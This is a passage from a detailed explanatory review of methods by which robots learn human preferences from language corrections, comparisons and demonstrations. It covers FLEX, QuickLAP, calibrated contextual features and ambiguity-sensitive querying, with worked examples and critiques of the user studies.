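The add-only method is ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) originally designed to work without verbal corrections (*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*). GPT-4o compares the user's demonstration with the robot's best path and proposes a feature that explains the difference. The remove-only method starts with every feature the model can generate and discards the irrelevant ones.

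The combined request has the same model, GPT-4o, rewrite the whole list at once, so FLEX's advantage over it comes from dividing up the task. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, more than two years before the FLEX paper appeared. A newer model might make all the edits correctly in one request, which would shrink this advantage.

The researchers ran each step separately in 105 trials. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of them, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six leads to at least one wrong edit.

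The researchers also simulated a robot arm that received five corrections in a row. In the coffee sequence, the user first sends the robot towards the bowl by mistake, then tells it to protect the laptop, and then to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone overlaps with the laptop, so a robot that avoids only laptops also avoids the phone. The fifth scene has no laptop, so such a robot no longer protects the phone. FLEX learned the correct reward function after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

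The user mentions the phone only in the fifth correction, so FLEX must usually have extended the laptop feature to other electronics before the user asked it to. This scored well on the test because the researchers had defined the correct preference as protecting all electronics.

### Results with people

Twelve people from a university pool, five of them novices with little or no experience of robots, corrected a simulated arm that used FLEX, the add-only method and the remove-only method in turn. They taught assigned preferences. In each of five rounds per method, they watched the robot's current movement and the correct one, then typed a correction. The table shows how their ratings of FLEX compared with those of the other two methods. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were really equal.)

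| Rating | FLEX and add only | FLEX and remove only |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task as the user wanted | FLEX higher (p = 0.035) | Not significant |
| Understood the user's intent | FLEX higher (p = 0.006) | FLEX higher (p = 0.031) |
| Avoided unintended changes | FLEX higher (p = 0.047) | Not significant (p = 0.074) |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant |
| Collaboration | Not significant | Not significant |

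The researchers later combined these typed corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward function by the end of the sequence. This suggests that the method can handle ordinary people's wording. But everyone saw the correct movement and taught a preference that most people would share, so the study did not test what happens when a user wants something unusual.

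### When only this laptop matters

Suppose the user's laptop holds an unfinished thesis, their phone is waterproof, and the other laptop on the desk is broken. They want the robot to keep coffee away from the first laptop only. Their correction would probably still be "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and the robot could store it in at least three ways:

| Stored feature | This laptop | The other laptop | The phone |
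|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to electronic objects | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Distance to laptops | Avoids | Avoids | Ignores |
| Distance to this laptop | Avoids | Ignores | Ignores |

Only the last row fits the user, but FLEX would probably store the first. The user could object that only this laptop matters, but FLEX would then have to add a laptop feature again, because generalising replaced the old one, leave it narrow this time, and mask the wider feature. The instructions for masking help here, since under them the model considers whether a feature treats several objects alike when only one is relevant. Even so, FLEX might get no further than the second row, because the model is instructed to average the distance over all objects of the same type, and the labels don't include whose laptop it is or what is on it.

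The FLEX paper acknowledges that common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. The generalising step builds on *GIFT*, by Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), which shows why it is hard to guess how broadly to generalise. For example, modelling clay belongs with a paintbrush if the user is packing art supplies, but not if they are setting aside painting supplies. Their method also used GPT-4o, which could vary unpredictably in how broadly it interpreted the user's intent, and it had no way to hold back when unsure.

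A newer model would probably be more consistent, but even a perfect model could not be certain what the user wants, because the sentence about the laptop contains no information about the phone. The robot would have to ask. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model guesses a hidden preference from a change in behaviour and can ask the person when it is uncertain.

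Until the robot has an answer, it seems reasonable to apply a warning to similar objects, because a detour takes a few seconds and a spill could ruin the phone. Extending a permission this way is riskier, because someone who lets the robot carry coffee past a waterproof phone has not agreed to let it carry coffee past the laptop.

### When the user says "even further"

The correction "Stay even further away from the laptop" is mainly about how strong the preference is, and FLEX discards this information. The laptop feature is already on the list, so FLEX adds nothing, and the robot keeps the same distance unless new demonstrations change the weights.

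Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use words to change the weights as well. The user corrects the robot by hand and speaks at the same time. An off-the-shelf language model identifies the relevant features, suggests how much each weight should change and rates its confidence. For each feature, the robot then calculates:

new weight = old weight + (v × d + s) / (k × v + 1)

Here d is how much the push changed the feature, s is the suggested change in weight, and v is the uncertainty of that suggestion. The number k sets how strongly the update favors the old weight, and is much higher for features the words don't refer to. If the suggestion is very certain, the weight changes by about s. If it is very uncertain, the weight changes by about d / k, which depends on the push rather than the suggestion.

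In the earlier knife example, a push increased the distance from the person by 0.4 metres and the path length by 0.3. Suppose k is 1 for relevant features and 100 for others. For distance, a clear sentence gives s = 1 and v = 0.25, while a vague one gives s = 0.2 and v = 10. For path length, both sentences give s = 0 and v = 10. The vague sentence leaves both features relevant.

| | Weight for distance | Weight for path length |
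|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | −1.00 |
| Push alone | 0.40 | −0.70 |
| Push with "Careful!" | 0.38 | −0.73 |
| Push with "Keep knives much further from people" | 0.88 | −1.00 |

With the clear sentence, the robot switches to the wider path after one correction instead of two, and does not become more tolerant of detours in general. The vague sentence has almost no effect beyond that of the push.

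Fifteen non-expert users tested the method in a driving simulator, where they corrected a car by steering and speaking. They first watched the driving they had to teach, so the preferences were assigned. They rated the method significantly more understandable and collaborative than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. They also preferred it overall, and it learned the assigned behaviour more accurately.

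A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method in simulations, but significantly worse with these users. The users often used indirect phrases such as "move to the right lane", which did not correspond directly to the car's features. In those cases, the full method could rely more on the steering.

Recording, transcribing and interpreting a spoken sentence also took about 3 to 6 seconds in these studies. A robot hand moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel 70 to 150 centimetres in that time, so the user has to push the robot to avert any immediate danger.

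### Which parts of the scene to ignore

FLEX works with a short list of named features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from 19 raw numbers for the position and rotation of a robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. With few demonstrations, a neural network can easily link the reward to the wrong numbers. For example, if the person sat on the left in every demonstration, the robot might learn to stay on the right.

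For each instruction, GPT-4o marks every number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", only the positions of the hand and the laptop should count. During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any effect on the reward:

penalty = sum of |reward with noise − reward without noise|

The network therefore learns to give the same reward wherever the person sits. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a single wrong mark could remove information the robot needs. In the simulations, deletion worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, while the penalty still worked. A method that gave the network the instruction but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform equally well.

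If the user says only "Stay away", a second model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and completes the command. It found the right meaning in 76% of cases. The completed commands also led to better marks:

| Command | Numbers marked relevant that really were | Relevant numbers found |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
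| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Two experts gave all 1,200 demonstrations on the real robot, so the results don't show how well the method works for non-expert users.

Masking could also hide the context. Suppose the robot measures the stove's temperature, and a user standing beside the hot stove says "Stay away from the stove". The sentence doesn't mention heat, so a model that takes it literally would mark the temperature as irrelevant. Training would then push the robot to behave the same way beside a cold stove, even if a demonstration showed otherwise. A more capable model might mark the temperature as relevant, but only by guessing that heat was the reason.

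### Asking what made an option better

A reason can also clarify a choice between two options. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms was better, which had the better value for each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The method assumes that features people don't mention are irrelevant, so it creates extra examples by swapping those features' values between the mushrooms and keeping the choice the same. If the mushrooms differ in six features and the user mentions two, the other four can be arranged in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so one answer provides 15 extra examples.

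This assumption can overgeneralize when preferences depend on context. A user who chooses the fast path beside a cold stove and mentions only time implies only that distance from the stove didn't matter in that situation. Peng, Sun and colleagues chose a cautious version, swapping only the values in the pair the person has just judged.

In one study, 36 people recruited online judged mushrooms by assigned scoring rules, with 12 people answering each of three kinds of question. People given the full set of questions taught the rules with fewer examples than those who made simple choices, and they weren't significantly more frustrated or slower. People who compared the features without describing what mattered were more frustrated and took longer than those who made simple choices, even though they had less to do than the full-set group. The groups were small, so these differences in frustration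 and time may be due to chance. In a separate test on flight bookings, GPT-4, released in March 2023, identified the relevant features from people's written descriptions.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use reasons without a list of features. In their example, a robot has to learn to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always chooses the large one. The robot may learn to pick up red boxes instead of large ones, and more questions of the same kind would not correct it.

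Their method, ReCouPLe, uses T5, a text encoder from 2019, to turn the reason into a direction in a space with many dimensions. A neural network places each trajectory in the same space, and the method splits it into two parts:

trajectory = part along the direction of the reason + remainder

Training makes the first part explain the user's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must also contribute equally to the reward of both options. If the user's reason is "the cube is larger", colour should end up in the remainder and stop influencing the choice.

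The researchers tested this with simulated cubes whose colours they swapped after training. In the picking task, the stricter version ranked 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a method that learned from choices alone. When the robot had to rely on camera images, the figures were 71% and 17%, so without reasons it was mostly choosing by colour. In the same task, the robot learned slightly more from 200 choices with reasons than from 2,000 without them. Giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices still gave 78% accuracy, which suggests that a robot could ask for reasons only occasionally.

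A program generated all the choices and reasons, and real people's reasons may be less tidy. Someone might say they chose the longer path "because the stove is hot". Both paths pass the same hot stove but differ in how far they stay from it, and the heat is why that difference matters. Even a robot that understood this would not know how much distance the user wants from a hot stove, or whether a warm one matters at all.

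## Asking how context changes one feature at a time

A robot can ask how a stove's heat changes the importance of distance from the stove before asking about the user's overall preference. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use such questions to learn their calibrated features. The robot asks a separate round of questions for each feature whose importance depends on context.

### What the robot learns for each feature

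A calibrated feature is a function of the ordinary feature and the whole situation:

calibrated value = f(φ(s), s)

Here s is the state, a list of numbers that describes a single moment. In the simulations the list had 23 numbers: 12 for the position and rotation of the robot's hand, nine for the positions of a person, a stove and a laptop, and two for the context, such as the stove's heat and the sharpness of the carried utensil. The ordinary feature φ(s) might be the horizontal distance from the hand to the stove. The function f is a small neural network, and each feature has its own. An output of 1 means the robot fully respects the feature.

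The 23 numbers aren't labeled to show which are context, so the network has to learn from the answers that heat changes the effect of stove distance and that, for most people, the utensil doesn't. A feature's effect can change gradually with context, whereas an earlier method cited in the paper could only switch a feature on or off.

Because the network also receives the hand's position, it can learn more than the effect of context. For example, the stove feature doesn't depend on height, but the network could learn that a hand high above a hot burner is acceptable. It could not learn anything about a child in the kitchen, because nothing in the state represents a child.

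The person, the stove and the laptop stayed in the same places in all the simulated states. A network trained on these states could rely on where the hand is in the room instead of how far it is from the stove. The simulations therefore don't show whether a calibrated feature would still work after the person moved to another chair.

### The contextual feature query

In a contextual feature query, the user sees two states and picks the one in which the robot better respects a named feature, given the context. The user can also answer that the two are equal. In the user study, people could view each state from several angles and switch back and forth before answering.

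The two states usually differ in context as well as position. A question might show the hand 20 centimetres from a warm stove and 40 centimetres from a very hot one. A robot never has to choose between these states, because the stove has only one temperature at a time. But the robot learns from the comparison how being too close to a warm stove ranks against being too close to a very hot one. If the stove were always equally hot in both states, the robot would learn only which distances are better at each temperature.

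*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* rejects asking people for numbers, though that would be more direct, because the robot would need a great many of them and people are unreliable when they put precise figures on their preferences. With comparisons, people only have to rank the options.

The "equal" answer lets people teach that a feature doesn't matter in some context. Someone who doesn't care how far the hand is from a cold stove can answer that 10 and 60 centimetres are equal. If they had to choose one, they would teach the robot a preference they don't have.

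### One query in the choice model

The method uses the Bradley-Terry model to predict P, the probability that the user picks state 1, with the calibrated values in place of the overall scores. The program records the answer as y, which is 1 for state 1, 0 for state 2 and 0.5 for "equal". Each answer then adds a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P)

The program multiplies the loss of "equal" answers by 10, then adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over all answers. The network's output can be any positive number during training, and the program rescales the values to between 0 and 1 afterwards.

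Take a query in which the hand is 10 centimetres from a cold stove in state 1 and 10 centimetres from a very hot one in state 2. A network that ignores heat gives both states the same value, so the gap between them is zero. If the user picks state 1, training widens the gap:

| Gap between the values | P(state 1) | Loss if the user picks state 1 | Loss if the user picks state 2 | Loss for "equal", times 10 |
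|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 11.3 |

Widening the gap from 0 to 2 lowers the loss for this answer from 0.69 to 0.13. For a pair that the user called equal, the loss is smallest when the gap is zero, and closing a gap of 2 lowers it by 4.3. One "equal" answer can therefore outweigh several ordinary choices. This helps the network learn flat regions, such as all distances from a cold stove, but it also makes careless "equal" answers more harmful.

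### Learning the weights afterwards

Once the calibrated features are ready, the program freezes them and learns the weights from the user's answers to a new question. The robot shows two states and asks which one the user prefers overall. The method worked best when the program ignored "equal" answers at this stage and asked about a different pair.

This division lets the robot reuse its calibrated features and lets the user skip questions about context for any feature that doesn't depend on it. But frozen features make some errors hard to correct later. Answers to single-feature questions mainly establish an order, and the same order can fit several sets of values. The two versions below rank every position the same way. As in the earlier example, path A passes close to the stove, and path B takes three seconds longer, which adds a penalty of 0.3.

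| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value close to a very hot stove | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value close to a warm stove | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Value far from either | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain from path B, very hot stove | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gain from path B, warm stove | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Preferred path, warm stove | B | A |

If the user's preference is version 1 but the robot has learned version 2, the robot will pass too close to a warm stove. The user can then choose path B in the overall questions until the weight of the stove feature rises above 1.5. That corrects the behaviour beside a warm stove, but beside a very hot one the robot will take detours of up to 12 seconds instead of 8.

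Inconsistent answers give some information about how far apart two states are in value, since people waver more between states they value almost equally. But the researchers note that comparisons reveal order rather than exact values, and in the simulations some calibrated features, such as distance to the person, stayed inaccurate even as the number of questions grew.

### Three tabletop tasks with simulated users

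The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried an object over a table. Each task had three features and two contextual factors:

- **Weighted block:** The stove's heat affects stove distance, and the block's weight affects its height above the table and its distance from the laptop.
- **Cup:** Heat again affects stove distance, and the fullness of the cup affects how upright the robot should hold it and how far it should stay from the laptop.
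- **Utensil:** Heat affects stove distance, and sharpness affects how far the utensil should be from the person and whether it may point at them.

For each task, the researchers generated 10,000 random states and used four-fifths for training and the rest for testing. The robot asked 100 contextual questions about each feature that depended on context. It then learned ten reward functions, each from a few overall questions. The researchers measured the percentage of test pairs that each learned reward function put in the correct order, averaged over the ten reward functions and six repetitions. Random guessing would score 50%.

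The competing methods used the same number of preparatory questions, but these were about overall preferences. One method trained a shared network on 10, 25 or 50 reward functions at once, so that the network might learn what they had in common, including the effects of context. Another trained on a single reward function. The table shows the best competing method in each setting.

| Task | Features affected by context | Calibrated, 5 questions | Best competitor, 5 questions | Calibrated, 10 questions | Best competitor, 10 questions |
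|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | Height above table | 80.4% | 66.3% | 84.4% | 69.7% |
| Block | Laptop distance | 79.4% | 66.5% | 82.8% | 70.5% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Cup | Stove distance | 74.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 69.2% |
| Cup | Cup angle | 76.3% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 68.8% |
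| Cup | Laptop distance | 81.4% | 69.0% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Utensil | Stove distance | 85.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Utensil | Distance to person | 82.7% | 69.1% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Utensil | Pointing at person | 80.2% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |

The largest gain was in the block task when heat affected only stove distance. There, calibrated features reached 80.2% after five questions, compared with 65.3% for the best competitor, a difference of about 15 percentage points. This is the "up to 15%" in the paper's abstract. The smallest gain, 3.9 points, was in the utensil task when context affected all three features.

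The average gain after five questions was about 12 points when context affected one feature and 7 points when it affected all three. The three-feature comparison is fairer, because in the one-feature tests the program knew in advance which feature depended on context. It used all 100 questions on that feature and left the other two unchanged, while the competing methods had to learn which feature it was from general answers. A competing network trained on 50 reward functions also received only two answers about each.

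In other respects, the researchers gave the competing methods some advantages. They allowed a more flexible reward formula and further adjustment of the shared network during the final questions, and they reported whichever variant did best.

No task had a feature for time, so the simulations didn't test the trade-off between safety and speed. They also scored single positions rather than whole movements. A path consists of many positions, and the simulations don't show how often an accuracy of about 80% on single positions would lead a robot to choose the wrong path.

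### What "10x fewer" counts

The abstract also reports that the method needs "10x fewer preference queries" than its competitors to reach the same accuracy. This figure counts only the overall questions at the end, not the preparatory questions, which the competitors also needed.

If the final stage took 5 questions with calibrated features and 50 with a competing method, a new user who taught three features would answer 305 questions instead of 350, or 13% fewer. If the robot reused those features for ten different tasks, the totals would be 350 and 800. The tenfold reduction therefore applies only when the robot already has the right calibrated features.

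The accuracies in the table directly support a more modest claim. In all 12 rows, calibrated features were more accurate after 5 questions than the best competitor was after 10, so they needed less than half as many questions to reach that accuracy.

The count also leaves out the pairs the program skipped because the user found the two states equal. About 4% of the test pairs were that close on average, so this makes little difference. The consistency of the simulated users probably matters more. With β set to 20, they picked the better of two states 88% of the time when the values differed by only 0.1, and they called two states equal only when the difference was 0.01 or less. Few people could judge distances from a stove that finely, so a real user would probably have to answer more questions for the same accuracy.

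### Twelve people teach two features

The user study tested only the first stage of the method. The 12 participants, whose written answers appeared earlier, taught their own preferences about two features in the utensil task, distance to the person and distance to the stove. After practising on 50 questions about how a cup's fullness should affect its distance from a laptop, they answered 100 questions about each feature.

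The program trained three versions of each feature, using the first 25 answers, the first 50 and all 100. Participants inspected these and the original, untrained feature without knowing which was which. They rated each version on four seven-point items about how well it captured their preference, for a total between 4 and 28, and ranked the four from best to worst.

| Average | Untrained | 25 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions |
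|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, both features | 12.3 | 19.4 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Rating, distance to person | 10.9 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Rating, distance to stove | 13.7 | 18.3 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Rank, both features (1 is best) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

All three trained versions scored significantly higher than the untrained feature, and the version trained with 50 questions scored significantly higher than the one trained with 25. The difference between 50 and 100 questions was not significant, and for the stove the average rating didn't change. The difference between 25 and 100 wasn't significant either, although it was larger than the one between 25 and 50. The researchers attributed the lack of further significant results to the large variation among only 12 people.

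The untrained feature was easy to beat because it ignores context. Participants had just written down how context should matter, so they could see at once that it was wrong. The gain from 25 to 50 questions is better evidence that the robot learned something specific to the user from the answers. An average of 22.7 is 5.7 out of 7 per item, which suggests that most people were fairly satisfied.

The study didn't compare contextual questions with any other way of teaching, so it can't show that they work better for people than written rules or demonstrations. Participants also judged coloured maps of the hand's possible positions and never saw the robot move. They never answered the overall questions, so nobody has shown that features taught by real people lead to accurate reward functions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* gives some reason for caution. Its robot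 usually learned better rewards when it learned the features first, but the results were less clear when novices had taught those features in a simulator.

### Whether people can judge one feature alone

The method depends on people answering the question that the robot asks. In the pair below, the stove is off in both states, and the user doesn't care about distance from a cold stove:

- **State 1:** The hand is 20 centimetres from the stove, and the knife points away from the person.
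- **State 2:** The hand is 60 centimetres from the stove, and the knife points at the person.

| What the user thinks the question means | Answer |
|---|---|
| In which state is the hand further from the stove? | State 2 |
| In which state is the distance better, given the heat? | Equal |
| Which state do I prefer overall? | State 1 |

Only the "equal" answer teaches the robot the right thing. An overall judgement would also count the knife twice, because the robot asks about the knife again in another round and learns a weight for it.

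The study trained people to read the question correctly, and the ratings suggest that most of them did. Participants saw the same 100 pairs in both rounds, once for distance to the person and once for distance to the stove. Comparing their answers across rounds could provide a better check, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. Someone who answered by overall preference would tend to give the same answer to a pair both times, even when the two features should have led to different answers.

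Other studies suggest that people can focus on one feature but don't always want to. Merker and colleagues asked 12 participants to concentrate on a named feature while comparing two movements of a robot carrying coffee. One participant found the cue helpful, but another said they "liked balancing the [features]" themselves. The study assigned participants their preferences and asked which movement they preferred, which left more room for other considerations than asking how well the robot respects one feature. In the study's simulations, answers about a single feature gave the robot no information about how to balance that feature against the rest, which is why calibrated features need the second stage.

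Questions about single features may also make people's choices more consistent. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two ways of driving and then name the feature most responsible for their choice. In a pilot with a few users, estimated consistency (β) was 5.65 with the extra question and 1.6 without it. When the options' scores differ by 0.5, this means picking the better one 94% of the time with the question and 69% without it. However, the program with the extra question also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which probably made them easier to compare. The study of calibrated features used random pairs, which don't have this advantage.

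Basu and colleagues also tried an "I don't know" answer, which the program ignored when learning about the features. The screen for contextual feature queries had no "I don't know" button. A participant who couldn't decide between 20 centimetres from a warm stove and 40 from a very hot one would probably have chosen "equal". The program would then have treated the two as equally good and given that answer ten times the usual weight.

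### Features the user can name

A robot can ask about "stove distance" only if it already has that feature and the user understands it. Distances and angles are easy to explain, but a feature that a neural network has learned may have no name. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a language model could write understandable features as code, as ALGAE does.

That would help with features that someone has thought of, but it wouldn't identify which of them depend on context. In the simulations with one affected feature, the researchers assumed that users could identify it. This seems reasonable for stove heat, but a user might not realise that they also want a heavy pan carried lower until they see the robot carry one.

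### Whether the weights stay fixed

Using calibrated features relies on the trade-off between features staying the same when the context changes. Neither the simulations nor the study with participants tested this. The researchers gave the simulated users fixed weights, and the participants never made choices that could be used to calculate theirs.

The assumption fits heat and sharpness well, since each affects only one or two features, but it fits poorly when a circumstance affects everything at once. If a user is in a hurry, for example, time matters more relative to every distance in the kitchen. The robot could treat this as a change in the weights and ask a few new overall questions, but it would have to know that the user was in a hurry. Or it could treat hurry as context, but it would then need to learn the effect separately for each feature or have a time feature that it could reshape.

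Researchers could check this assumption by learning a person's weights from choices beside a cold stove, then testing how well those weights predict the same person's choices beside a hot one. If the predictions are much less accurate than for new choices beside the cold stove, either the calibrated features are inaccurate or the weights have changed.

### Contexts that random questions miss

In the simulations, the calibrated stove feature should have given every position the same value when the stove was off, but the robot still treated some positions as worse than others. The same happened with an empty cup near a laptop. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues explain that random pairs can leave out important situations.

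The definition of the simulated preference suggests that more random questions would not have helped, and that someone would have had to include a cold stove deliberately. The simulated user ignored distance only when the stove's heat was exactly 0, which practically never happened because the heat was a random number between 0 and 1. At the slightest heat, the correct value directly above the stove dropped from 1 to 0, and the hand had to move through about 40% of the distance range before it was fully acceptable. The robot therefore applied what it had learned from stoves that were barely on to one that was off.

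The full cup caused a different problem, in that the learned feature was low almost everywhere and missed most of the rise in the correct value. That value is 0 until the hand has covered about 87% of the distance range, and rises only near the edge of the robot's reach. Two random positions with a full cup are usually both too close to the laptop, so the simulated user calls them equal. Giving "equal" answers extra importance probably flattened the feature further.

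The researchers didn't see the same failures in the user study, where the eight heat levels included off. Even so, few of the study's random questions would have compared two positions with the stove off. If all levels were equally likely, an average of one pair in 64 would do so, and there was about a two-thirds chance that the version trained on 25 answers had no such pair. This might help explain why participants ranked that version of the stove feature no higher, on average, than the untrained one. Everyone saw the same pairs, so a gap in the set would have affected all 12 participants.

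### Covering one context thoroughly

The researchers suggest choosing questions more cleverly, creating extra training examples from existing answers, or collecting many answers within a single important context. Choosing questions more cleverly can help only if the candidate questions include the important situations. For a stove, a designer could make sure that some questions show it switched off.

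For the last of these suggestions, they point to feature traces, which Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. To teach a robot about distance from a laptop, the user places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature's value should be lower at each position than at the one before. If the program records ten positions, it gets 45 ordered pairs from one movement, all in the same context. A few traces with a full cup would show the robot where the value starts to rise as its hand approaches the laptop, provided that the user moved the hand all the way out to that point.

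Feature traces would have to change before they could teach the effects of context. The original method assumes that all traces start at the same feature value and all end at the same value. This is sensible for a distance, but a trace that starts above a warm stove shouldn't have the same starting value as one that starts above a very hot stove. The program could apply the assumption only to traces from the same context, and use contextual feature queries to compare contexts.

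An ordinary trace also can't express indifference, because it always leads from more to less. Ngui and colleagues solved this for the robot that had to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup by adding "no preference" traces, in which every position should have the same value. A user could move the hand once across a cold stove and mark the whole movement as acceptable. Ten recorded positions would then give 45 "equal" pairs. We don't yet know whether non-expert users would think to demonstrate that something doesn't matter.

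## Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A person guiding a robot's arm past a stove has to control several things at once, such as the arm's distance from the stove, the height of its hand and the tilt of the cup it carries. If the distance varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on the cup. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, but the robot can detect the variation, tell the user which feature it is unsure about and ask for help with it.

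### Why people neglect some features

*Robots That Know What to Ask*, which Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, gives three explanations for uneven teaching. People can't attend to every feature at once, some features are physically hard to control, and sometimes the surroundings give people no chance to show what they want. For example, if a laptop is at the far edge of the table, the robot's arm never comes near it, whatever the person prefers.

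There is some evidence that people who know what they want can still fail to show it because the teaching is physically difficult. In a study by Losey and colleagues, 12 people, 11 of them with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high above the table. Pushing the arm down could also tilt the cup. A robot that learned from every aspect of a push changed its weight for the cup's angle in the wrong direction significantly more often than one that learned from a single feature. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people demonstrated tasks such as picking up a peg and wrapping a cable. When the robot replayed the demonstrations, most failures came from slipping grasps, poor alignment and similar errors, and few from misunderstanding the goal.

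One remedy is to train the teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026), novices practised with augmented-reality cues laid over the scene. They later gave demonstrations without the cues, and robots that learned from these succeeded more often than robots taught by people who had received only general feedback. The benefit carried over to new objects two months later. However, each group had only ten people, and experts had defined the demonstration styles to choose from. Such training could make people more consistent, but the robot would still need a way to find out which features a particular person had left unclear.

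### Finding the neglected features

The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* is called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, or ASQ. It gives each feature its own β, the number that represents how consistently a person acts on a preference:

chance of a demonstration ∝ e^(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

A demonstration depends only on the product of β and the weight w. Someone who cares a lot about the laptop (w = 1) but hardly attends to it (β = 0.1) therefore produces the same demonstrations as someone who attends to it fully (β = 1) but cares little (w = 0.1). More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between these two people.

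ASQ relies on the fact that people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it. It works in five steps:

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the first demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with two reference distributions, one for people who attend to the feature and one for people who don't.
3. It considers every combination of features that the user might have neglected and picks the most probable one.
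4. It names those features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations, relying mainly on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

The reference distributions are needed because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers built them from simulated users. For each possible combination of features, a program generated 20 demonstrations by a user who cared about those features and ignored the others. It then repeatedly drew ten demonstrations at random and recorded the variance of each feature. Suppose the variance in a real user's laptop distance is eight times as common among simulated users who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it. If the prior probability of each was 50%, the probability that the real user ignored the laptop is now 8/9, or 89%.

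Four features can be combined in only 16 ways, but 20 can be combined in more than a million. People also let irrelevant features vary, such as the distance to an apple. The language model GPT-5.2 therefore first removes the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This avoids pointless questions, but it could also remove a feature that matters to an unusual user.

In simulation, an arm carried a coffee cup over a table after ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. With up to five extra demonstrations, ASQ recovered the correct reward faster than a method that asked about features at random. But neglect did not always cause bad behaviour. A simulated user who ignored the height above the table could still happen to keep the arm low by attending to the other three features.

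### Naming the feature to real users

The researchers then tested the request for new demonstrations with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants had an average age of 28.5 and rated their experience of operating robots at 4.2 out of 7, so they weren't complete beginners. Everyone received the same four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and from people. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, under each of three conditions:

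| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently move | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Normalised reward rates the robot's preferred movements on a scale from the worst available movement to the best. Naming the feature raised this score by about 2% of the scale, while the other two kinds of request lowered it slightly. The differences between naming the feature and the other conditions were statistically significant.

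The improvement depended on step 5, in which the robot adjusts how much it relies on each set of demonstrations. Without that adjustment, the result after an explanation was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the adjustment, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by justifying the assumption that people were attending to the named feature, rather than by producing much better demonstrations.

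The explanation changed what people did. Nearly all reported that they had emphasised the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's movement often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But when the robot said it was unsure about the distance to the laptop, people understood this in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than they had without the explanation, while others kept as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 on the feature's scale. For distance to a person, it rose from 0.022 to 0.099. The researchers suggest showing pictures of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

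Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement and two preferred no guidance. One who liked seeing the movement found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start from scratch. A robot could show its movement and also name the feature it is unsure about, but the study didn't test this combination.

The study also didn't test whether ASQ can detect neglect in real people's teaching. The robot always named the correct feature, and the first demonstrations were a fixed set, not ones participants gave. Participants also couldn't be indifferent to a feature, because all four were assigned goals. The researchers suggest that a future version should first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

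### Comparisons in place of new demonstrations

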